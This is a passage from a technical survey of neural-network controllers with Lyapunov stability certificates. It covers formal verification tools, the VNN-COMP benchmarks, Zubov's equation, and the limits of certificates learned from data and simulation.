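| vehicle following a path | 2 | 3 in both variables | 39 s |
| planar quadrotor | 6 | 0.75 m in position, 90° in tilt | 1.1 h |
| pendulum, angle sensor only | 4 | 72° in angle, 18° in its estimate | 94 s |
| quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 0.1 m in height, 36° in tilt | 8.9 h |

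Yang and colleagues also compared the speed of α,β-CROWN and mixed-integer programming on networks trained with Wu and co-authors' method. For a pendulum, mixed-integer programming took 7.8 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 11.3, most of which was startup time. α,β-CROWN was faster on the other two systems. It took 129 seconds for a pole on a cart, which has four state variables, while mixed-integer programming took 448. For the planar aircraft, α,β-CROWN took 217 seconds and mixed-integer programming took 1,935, although both methods used the faulty region.

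### Controllers that do not see the whole state

The last two systems in the table have controllers that see only part of the state. A lidar, for example, measures distances but not speeds. Control engineers handle this with an observer, a state estimator such as the Kalman filter. Yang and colleagues trained a neural observer together with the controller and V:

next estimate = f(estimate, u) + φ(estimate, measured − expected) − φ(estimate, 0).

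The first term predicts the next state from the model. The other two cancel when the measurement is as expected, so a correct estimate stays correct. If the estimate is wrong, the network φ has to reduce the error.

Convergence now means that both the state and the estimation error go to zero. V therefore depends on both, which doubles the number of variables. The pendulum has four variables instead of two, and the quadrotor, which only has to hold its height and stay level, has eight. Six lidar rays with a range of 5 metres measure the quadrotor's distance to the ground. Sum-of-squares methods cannot handle this sensor because the measured distance involves the cosine of the tilt and is capped at the maximum range. Yang and colleagues describe the resulting certificates as the first formal ones for neural controllers of this kind.

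Such a certificate is harder to use than one for a fully measured state. To know that the quadrotor starts in the certified region, the operator has to know, among other things, that its estimated height is within 5 centimetres of its true height. The operator cannot confirm this from the observer, which only estimates the state. The proof also assumes that the sensors have no noise and that nothing is uncertain except the starting state and its estimate.

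### Zubov's equation

Even the largest sublevel set that passes may be far smaller than the region of attraction, because V may have the wrong shape. The Soviet mathematician Vladimir Zubov found an equation whose solution has exactly the right one. For a closed loop dx/dt = f(x), it is

∇W(x)·f(x) = −Ψ(x)(1 − W(x)),

where Ψ is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. The solution W is also zero at the equilibrium, lies between 0 and 1 elsewhere in the region of attraction, and approaches 1 at the region's edge. The set where W < 1 is then exactly the region of attraction.

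One solution comes from the total cost J that a trajectory accumulates if each moment costs Ψ. Setting W = 1 − e^(−J) satisfies the equation. If a trajectory never converges, J is infinite and W is 1. For the clipped system dx/dt = x + u with u = −2x, let Ψ be 4x² up to |x| = 1/2 and 1 beyond it. Then

W = 1 − e^(−2x²) for |x| ≤ 1/2, and W = 1 − 1.213(1 − |x|) for 1/2 ≤ |x| < 1.

W is 0.39 at x = 0.5, 0.88 at 0.9 and 0.99 at 0.99, and reaches 1 exactly where recovery becomes impossible.

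For most systems nobody can write down a formula for W, but a network can learn it. Li and colleagues use a two-stage method that trains a network V, with outputs between 0 and 1, to satisfy a version of Zubov's equation while also training the controller. They add training data from simulation, and 0.01 seconds of it is enough to be useful because the total cost from a state is the cost over a short time plus the total cost from the state the system then reaches. Unlike the previous methods, theirs does not need a working controller to start from.

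The equation also helps with choosing training states. In the cart-pole task, the region of attraction fills less than 1% of the final training box, so nearly all randomly chosen states would lie outside it. Li and colleagues instead search for some states where V is below a threshold near 1 and others where V is almost exactly 1, which gives them states on both sides of the region's boundary. They also enlarge the box during training to include every state that a converging trajectory visits. In the second stage, they remove the remaining counterexamples, as Yang and colleagues do.

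Ablation experiments on the cart-pole and the planar quadrotor tested what each part of the method contributes. With random training states, or without the first stage, no run produced a working controller. With the first stage alone, all the sampled trajectories converged in every run, but the search still found counterexamples to the Lyapunov function V. A controller can therefore work well even when its certificate is wrong, and the second stage makes a proof possible.

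The next table compares the volumes of the resulting regions, averaged over training runs. The middle column gives the volumes for a method that Zhouxing Shi, Cho-Jui Hsieh and Huan Zhang published in 2024.

| System | Variables | Yang and colleagues | Shi and co-authors | Two-stage | Check of the two-stage region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 217 | 306 | 1,169 | proof, 4 s |
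| cart-pole | 4 | – | 0.93 | 306 | proof, 21 h |
| planar quadrotor | 6 | 2.3 | 45 | 6.6 million | no counterexample found |
| three-dimensional quadrotor | 12 | – | – | 1.2 billion | sampled trajectories |

Comparing volumes exaggerates the improvement in higher dimensions. The region for the planar quadrotor has about 150,000 times the volume of the region found by Shi and co-authors, but in six dimensions it extends about seven times as far in each direction. For the cart-pole, a factor of 330 in volume means about four times as far. The comparison also favours the two-stage method because the older methods are limited to the box that the designer chose.

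The two largest regions have no proof. For the three-dimensional quadrotor, more than a million sampled trajectories all converged. If the samples are independent, this shows with 95% confidence that fewer than about three starts in a million fail. But a long enough search found states in the region where V does not decrease, so V is not a Lyapunov function on that region.

### Training for the proof

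A verifier may fail to verify a stable controller with a valid Lyapunov function V because the verifier's bounds are too loose. Shi and co-authors use certified training, which adds these bounds to the training objective. This is possible because the bounds are differentiable functions of the weights.

Suppose in the earlier example that the next state is ax, where training can change a. At a = 0.6, V = x² falls at every nonzero state, so a search for counterexamples finds none and training on them leaves a unchanged. But on the box from 0.5 to 1, the simple upper bound on the change in V is a² − 0.25 = 0.11, which is too loose to prove that V falls. Certified training uses this bound as a loss and lowers a to just below 0.5, where the bound becomes negative. Alternatively, it can split the box at 0.75, which makes the bound negative on both halves with a still at 0.6. The method combines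 these approaches by keeping a list of boxes that cover the region, adjusting the weights to lower their bounds, and splitting any box whose bound stays positive.

The example also shows that, without a split, training would make the controller react more strongly than stability requires, merely because this simplifies the proof. In their tutorial, Li and colleagues report that, for the planar quadrotor, a model produced by certified training took a fifth as long to verify as one trained on counterexamples. In the table above, the region certified with this method for the same system also had about 19 times the volume of Yang and colleagues' region.

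*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) includes a report from the team behind the α,β-CROWN verifier on a new technique that discards the parts of a box that linear bounds already settle. For neural Lyapunov functions, the technique cut both the number of subproblems and the total running time by more than half.

### The 2026 competition

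*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* compares verifiers on the same Lyapunov problems and on hardware of equal cost. The α,β-CROWN team supplied the benchmark, which uses a planar quadrotor with six state variables and a controller from certified training. For each of the 80 problems, verifiers had to determine whether the Lyapunov condition holds at every state where the Lyapunov function V lies between two randomly chosen values. They had less than half a minute per problem on average.

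| Tool | Conditions proved | Counterexamples found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 9 | 71 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 8 | 72 |

No other tool solved any of the problems. SuperSimple computes the same kind of linear bounds as α,β-CROWN but never splits a box. It solved 99% of a benchmark on malware classifiers, where each problem concerns small changes to one input. A Lyapunov condition has to hold over a much larger set of inputs, where a single linear bound is rarely tight enough.

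The benchmark replaces the quadrotor's equations of motion, which contain sines and cosines, with a small ReLU network so that more tools can take part. In this respect it is easier than a real quadrotor. The whole problem has only 275 parameters. As with Dai's method, the proofs apply to the network rather than the original equations.

They also depend on the verifier's code being correct. Vibecheck is new, and its developers had the AI system Claude Code write it over two months. It gave no wrong answers in the competition's regular track, and it agreed with α,β-CROWN on how many of the Lyapunov conditions hold. Across the regular benchmarks, NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is harder to check. The organisers eventually want every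 verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check.

Rounding is another weak point, because the theory behind the bounds uses exact real numbers and computers round after every operation. A condition that holds by a tiny margin in one program may fail in another, or on the processor that runs the controller. This is a further reason to prove that V falls by a definite amount.

### How far the proofs reach

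Yang and colleagues' eight-variable quadrotor with lidar is the largest system among these proofs to have a Lyapunov certificate for its original equations of motion. Harapanahalli and Coogan's contraction certificate covers a ten-variable quadrotor, but only for small tracking errors and disturbances. Dai's method handled twelve variables, but with a neural network in place of the equations. In continuous time, the two-stage method proved convergence for systems with at most four variables. For the six-variable planar quadrotor, Li and colleagues could prove only that trajectories never leave one sublevel set, and that proof took 58 hours.

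Verification is harder in continuous time because the Lyapunov condition multiplies the gradient of V by the dynamics, and linear bounds on products are loose. Li and colleagues' verifier is still faster than dReal, which took 30 to 10,000 times as long on the two-variable systems and returned no result for the cart-pole.

The main obstacle is that the number of boxes grows with dimension, as it did with Berkenkamp and colleagues' grids. A good verifier uses large boxes wherever V falls steeply, so it needs fewer than a uniform grid would, but the number still grows with dimension. A humanoid robot has dozens of state variables, and its foot impacts cause discontinuities in its motion.

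Alfred Tarski's algorithm can in principle decide whether a polynomial V meets the Lyapunov condition for a polynomial system, but no algorithm can do this for every system that contains sines over an unbounded set of states. The sine is zero exactly at the multiples of π, so formulas that contain it can express equations whose unknowns are whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution.

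The argument does not apply to a bounded box, where the sine has only finitely many zeros. There, branch-and-bound always finishes if the condition holds with some margin at every state, because splitting the box into small enough pieces makes the bounds tight enough. It may run forever if the margin shrinks to zero somewhere, as it does at the equilibrium. In practice the verifier runs out of time long before this difference matters and returns "unknown", which leaves open whether the controller is unstable, V is unsuitable or the bounds are too loose.

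## Stability certificates when the dynamics are learned from data

A verifier checks equations, but for many machines nobody has accurate ones, and engineers know the dynamics f only from measurements of states, actions and the resulting motion. They can fit a model to these measurements and prove that the model converges, but the machine may behave differently. To prove that the machine converges, they must also relate its dynamics to the model's, and every known way of doing this relies on an assumption that the data cannot confirm.

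Berkenkamp and colleagues used the error bars of a Gaussian process to extend a stability certificate from the learned model to the real system. Later work bounds the error of a neural model between samples, fits only stable models, or learns a Lyapunov function directly from trajectories and estimates how often that function fails.

### Bounding the error between samples

Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, fit a neural network φ(x, u) to measured values of dx/dt = f(x, u). They then train a controller and a Lyapunov function V on this model. Take a state and action that nobody measured, and let the nearest measured pair be at most δ away. Between the two, f changes by at most K_f·δ and the model by at most K_φ·δ, where K_f and K_φ are their Lipschitz constants. At the measured pair they differ by at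 most α, the largest error at any sample. So

‖f(x, u) − φ(x, u)‖ ≤ K_f·δ + α + K_φ·δ.

If the norm of V's gradient never exceeds M, the model error changes dV/dt by at most M times the error bound. The solver dReal therefore has to prove that, under the model, V decreases at a rate of at least β, where β is larger than that product. This is the continuous-time form of the perturbation inequality.

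Suppose an engineer measures the clipped closed loop, dx/dt = x + u with u = −2x, for x between −1 and 1. Its slope is at most 1 in magnitude, so K_f = 1. Let K_φ = 1 as well. If every state lies within 0.02 of a sample and the model's error at each sample is at most 0.01, the error bound is 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.05. With V = x², M is 2, so V has to fall faster than 0.1. It falls at a rate of about 2x² up to |x| = 1/2 and 2|x|(1 − |x|) beyond.

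| Error bound | Decrease needed | States that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | none |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.224 < \|x\| < 0.947 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.1 < \|x\| < 0.990 |
| 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.022 < \|x\| < 0.9995 |

The engineer needs 50 evenly spaced samples in one dimension to put every state within 0.02 of a sample. A square grid over the same range takes 5,000 samples in two dimensions and 3.4 trillion in six. Halving the distance in six dimensions multiplies the number of samples by 64. These counts assume a fixed controller. Otherwise, the engineer must also sample the actions, which adds a dimension for each actuator.

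One of Zhou and colleagues' tasks shows how demanding this is. A vehicle follows a circular path, and the state consists of its distance from the path and its heading error. They list K_f below 45, K_φ = 108, δ = 0.0001 and α = 0.007, so the error bound is 0.0223. With M = 4.43, V must fall at a rate of at least 0.099, and they required 0.1.

But a distance of 0.0001 requires at least 4.8 trillion samples, because the states fill a disc of radius 0.8, the action ranges from −5 to 5, and each sample covers only a ball of radius 0.0001. The largest dataset that Zhou and colleagues report has 9 million points, for an oscillator with two state variables and no input. With that many points in the vehicle task, δ could not be below 0.008, and V would have to fall at a rate of 5.5 instead of 0.1. Sampling only the actions that the finished controller takes would still require roughly half a billion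 points.

The certificates may still be correct. Zhou and colleagues tested their Lyapunov functions on the true equations of all three simulated systems and found them valid. But they also computed K_f for the vehicle from its true equations, which an engineer with an unknown plant could not do. As with the smoothness bound for a Gaussian process, data can refute a guess at K_f but cannot confirm it.

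### The gap around the equilibrium

The test always fails close to the equilibrium, where V has zero gradient and cannot decrease at the rate β. In the table, the inner edge shrinks as the square root of the error bound, so an error bound 100 times smaller makes the uncertified interval only 10 times smaller. With an error bound of 0.05, using the gradient at each state instead of its largest value M would move the inner edge from 0.224 to 0.05. No proof could move it closer, because a constant error of 0.05 shifts the equilibrium by 0.05.

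Without further knowledge of the dynamics, the engineer can prove only an ultimate bound. Zhou and colleagues exclude a ball around the equilibrium, with radius 0.1 for the vehicle and 0.4 for a pendulum. (Their printed solver condition compares these numbers with the squared distance, which would make the radii 0.32 and 0.63.) To prove convergence to the equilibrium itself, they assume that the engineer knows the linear approximation of the dynamics there and that the excluded ball lies inside a region of attraction established with a quadratic Lyapunov function.

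The published vehicle controller shows why this assumption needs a separate check. At the goal it outputs 5·tanh(0.1974), or 0.974, but a vehicle driving around a unit circle at unit speed needs an action of exactly 1 to stay on it. The controlled vehicle would therefore settle about 0.0009 off the path. This offset is harmless, but it means the goal is not an equilibrium. The solver could not have detected this because the fault lies inside the excluded ball.

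### When the designer knows which functions appear

The sample counts fall dramatically if the designer knows the form of the equations and lacks only the coefficients. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, assume that

dx/dt = A·Z(x, u),

where Z is a known list of functions and A an unknown matrix. For a pendulum the list could be the angle, the speed, the sine of the angle and the torque. Four suitably different measurements then determine A exactly, provided they contain no noise. The list may contain functions that the true equations don't need, since their coefficients come out as zero.

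Under these assumptions, the fitted model matches the plant exactly. The paper's first theorem is therefore the ordinary Lyapunov theorem with the fitted matrix inserted, and any proof about the model also holds for the plant.

Their second theorem allows noise in the measurements of dx/dt, though not in the states. Write the noise as a matrix D with one column per sample, and assume that DDᵀ is at most ΔΔᵀ for a known Δ. Many matrices A then fit the data, and V must fall for all of them. If Z₀ holds the values of Z at the samples and Z₀† is its right inverse, noise changes dV/dt by at most the product of p = ‖Δᵀ∇V‖ and q = ‖Z₀†Z(x, u)‖. The theorem requires

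2·(dV/dt under the fitted model) + a·p² + q²/a < 0

at every state except the equilibrium, for some positive number a. This is enough because a·p² + q²/a is never less than 2pq. Training adjusts a together with the two networks.

Unlike Zhou and colleagues' bound, this bound allows convergence to the equilibrium itself. Every function in Z is zero there, so the possible model error shrinks as the state approaches the equilibrium, just as it did with the weak actuator.

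Hu and colleagues tested the method on three simulated systems:

| System | Samples | Region | Excluded radius | Largest radius the local proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz system, a standard chaotic example | 300 | within 1 of zero in each variable | 0.1 | 0.83 |
| iron ball held up by a magnet | 50 | air gap within 1.5 mm of 7 mm | 0.04 | 0.062 |
| pendulum, noise up to 0.01 | 50 | angle up to 180°, speed up to 2 rad/s | 0.05 | 0.21 |

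The radii are in rescaled units, with each variable running from −1 to 1. Hu and colleagues used dReal to prove the conditions outside the excluded ball. Inside it, they used the linear approximation and a bound on how sharply the dynamics curve away from it. They estimated that bound by taking the largest value at densely sampled states, so this step is not rigorous. For the magnet, the proof would fail if the true maximum were more than about 54% above the sampled one. They also sampled only inside the excluded ball, although the argument needs the bound in a somewhat larger region. Interval arithmetic over that larger region would give a rigorous bound everywhere the argument needs one.

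More data does not improve the noisy certificate much. Hu and colleagues let Δ grow with the square root of the number of samples, and report that larger datasets made the conditions harder to satisfy, though they still succeeded with 1,000 samples. Z₀† shrinks at about the rate Δ grows, so with a suitable a the combined uncertainty should stay roughly constant. The theorem allows noise that always acts in the worst direction, so it does not benefit from the averaging that would reduce the effect of random noise over many samples.

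The data cannot confirm the assumption that the list is complete throughout the region. Suppose the designer of a pendulum controller lists the angle but not its sine. The fit would look perfect for angles up to 0.1 radians, where the two differ by less than 0.0002, far below the noise in the third example, but at 1.5 radians they differ by 0.5.

### Models that are stable by design

Another approach allows training to produce only stable models. *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models* (Manek and Kolter, 2020) introduced the velocity correction described earlier, which makes V fall at a set rate. The correction divides by the gradient of V, so V must have no minimum other than the equilibrium. Manek and Kolter therefore represent V by a network that is convex in its input, optionally after a smooth invertible change of coordinates.

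Their theorem holds for any bounded weights, so even a randomly initialised network that has seen no data is globally exponentially stable. The theorem therefore provides no evidence about the plant. For example, suppose the plant is dx/dt = x, which diverges, and the model must make V = x²/2 fall at a rate of at least V. Even if the uncorrected network learns the plant perfectly, the correction changes its output from x to −x/2, so the model converges while the plant diverges. Only the prediction error, 1.5|x|, reveals the mismatch.

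If the plant does converge, the restriction can improve predictions. Manek and Kolter modelled a damped pendulum with eight links, which has 16 state variables. An ordinary network's error kept growing over the simulation, but the stable model's error eventually fell, because the model and the true pendulum come to rest at the same point.

Harting and colleagues learned models of three simulated systems, each with two state variables, from trajectories. Each model has a bounded region of attraction that is known exactly, and they measured how well it matches the true system's region. For a model of two connected electrical generators, 3.3% of the test states inside the learned region diverged under the true equations. The figure was 0.7% for the harder of two oscillators and rounded to zero for the easier one. An operator who relied on the learned region would therefore sometimes start the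 real system from a state that diverges.

Forcing global stability on such a system can also reduce accuracy. On the harder oscillator, the median relative error of predicted trajectories was 0.65 with Manek and Kolter's globally stable model and 0.08 with Harting and colleagues' model. On the generators, the globally stable model was more accurate, with an error of 0.002 against 0.014, because a small change to those dynamics makes them globally stable.

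*Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates* (Pauli and Barreau, 2026) uses the correction to train a controller for a plant whose equations are known. At each state, the method computes the closed loop's velocity and a corrected version of it, the surrogate, which is stable by construction. Training adjusts the controller and V to shrink the difference e(x) between the two. Let ω(x) be V's required rate of decrease divided by the length of its gradient. Pauli and Barreau prove that the real closed loop is globally asymptotically stable if e(x) < ω(x) everywhere outside a ball in which a linear controller already works.

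This condition is the usual Lyapunov condition in another form. Where V falls fast enough, e is zero. Elsewhere, e equals ω minus the ratio of V's actual rate of decrease to the length of its gradient, so e is below ω exactly when V falls. The surrogate is a useful training target, but it does not make the condition easier to prove. Pauli and Barreau did not verify the condition formally. In a check on a grid, the Lyapunov condition failed only near the origin.

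In Pauli and Barreau's simulations, the learned controller brought a system with a destabilising cubic term to rest from all 24 starting states, half of them outside the training region. A linear controller did so from 8 of the 24. On an oscillator, the fastest version of the learned controller settled in a median of 6 seconds but at times required an input of 8,614. A gentler version took 12.6 seconds, and its input never exceeded 29. Pauli and Barreau leave actuator limits to future work.

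By the same reasoning, if a learned model's velocity may be wrong by up to E, then e(x) + E must stay below ω(x). The engineer again needs a bound on the model's error between samples, which the stable construction does not provide.

### Estimating how often a certificate fails

A Lyapunov function can also be learned from trajectories without a model. In *Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, Boffi, Tu and colleagues (2020) draw n starting states at random, record the trajectory from each, and look for a V that falls by some margin along every recorded trajectory. If they find one, they can bound the probability that V fails to fall somewhere on a new trajectory from the same distribution of starts. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is k/n, where k is the number of adjustable parameters in V.

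The constants in this bound are large, so they test V on fresh trajectories. Their most realistic example is a physics simulation of Minitaur, a four-legged robot. Each trajectory begins with a random push, and a hand-tuned controller returns the robot to standing. V fails on a trajectory if it does not decrease as required at some step, whether or not the robot falls. They trained on 50,000 trajectories and tested V on another 10,000. In the median of 30 repetitions, they could conclude with 99% confidence that V fails on at most 1.11% of trajectories, which corresponds to about 80 failures in the test.

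This result requires neither equations nor a Lipschitz constant, and the method works with foot contacts, which make the motion discontinuous. But the result covers only new pushes from the same distribution. If the real pushes are harder or come from other directions, the 1.11% no longer applies, and no amount of data from the old distribution can show whether the real pushes will differ in these ways.

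Boffi and colleagues also use the failure rate to show how V behaves across a whole region. Suppose that V fails the decrease condition for at most 1% of starting states in a ball of radius 1. These states cannot fill a smaller ball with more than 1% of the volume, so every state well inside the region is near one that meets the condition. The distance between them is at most 0.1 in two dimensions but can be as much as 0.46 in six. If neighbouring trajectories stay close together, V must also decrease, slightly more slowly, along trajectories from the states that fail the condition.

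The argument again fails in a ball around the equilibrium. Shrinking its radius to 0.1 requires a number of trajectories proportional to 10⁴·k in two dimensions and 10¹²·k in six. The argument also assumes that neighbouring trajectories stay close, which is a stronger stability property than the one V is meant to establish. A finite set of trajectories cannot confirm this assumption for all starting states.

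### From simulation to real machines

*Learning Stability Certificate for Robotics in Real-World Environments* (Shen, 2025) addresses robots whose control software cannot be inspected. A network takes the tracking error e and outputs a positive definite matrix Q, which defines a quadratic form V in e and its rate of change. Shen accepts V as a certificate of input-to-state stability if dV/dt ≤ ε for some positive constant ε.

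That condition is too weak because it allows V to grow at the rate ε forever, so the tracking error can grow without limit. Sontag's condition requires V to fall whenever the state is large compared with the disturbance. Any finite record also meets the weaker condition if V is multiplied by a small enough number. Shen uses a training loss designed to make V decrease, with dV/dt ≤ −γ, but tolerates violations to allow for noisy data. Despite its title, the paper describes no robot trial and gives no success rates.

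Zhou, Boffi, Harting, Hu, Pauli, and their co-authors also ran all their experiments in simulation. Among the hardware trials described earlier, Aswani and colleagues flew a quadrotor with a guarantee, but they used a linear backup controller and assumed the error bound. Cho and colleagues ran uncertified neural policies on three robots. Neither trial tested a certified neural controller on its real plant.

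Most of these simulations also leave out sensor error. The papers led by Zhou, Hu and Manek fit f to values of dx/dt, which engineers often compute from successive positions. If each position is accurate to 0.1 millimetres and the readings are 10 milliseconds apart, the computed speed can be wrong by 0.02 metres per second. The vehicle certificate of Zhou and colleagues tolerates a total model error of about 0.0226 in comparable units, so this error alone would use up nearly all of it. Taking readings further apart would reduce the error but blur fast changes.

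A useful hardware trial would therefore start the machine from points throughout the certified region, including near the edge, and record both whether it reached its goal and how its measured motion compared with the model's prediction at every step. A single discrepancy above the assumed bound, after allowing for sensor error, would show that the proof's premise is false, even if every run converged.
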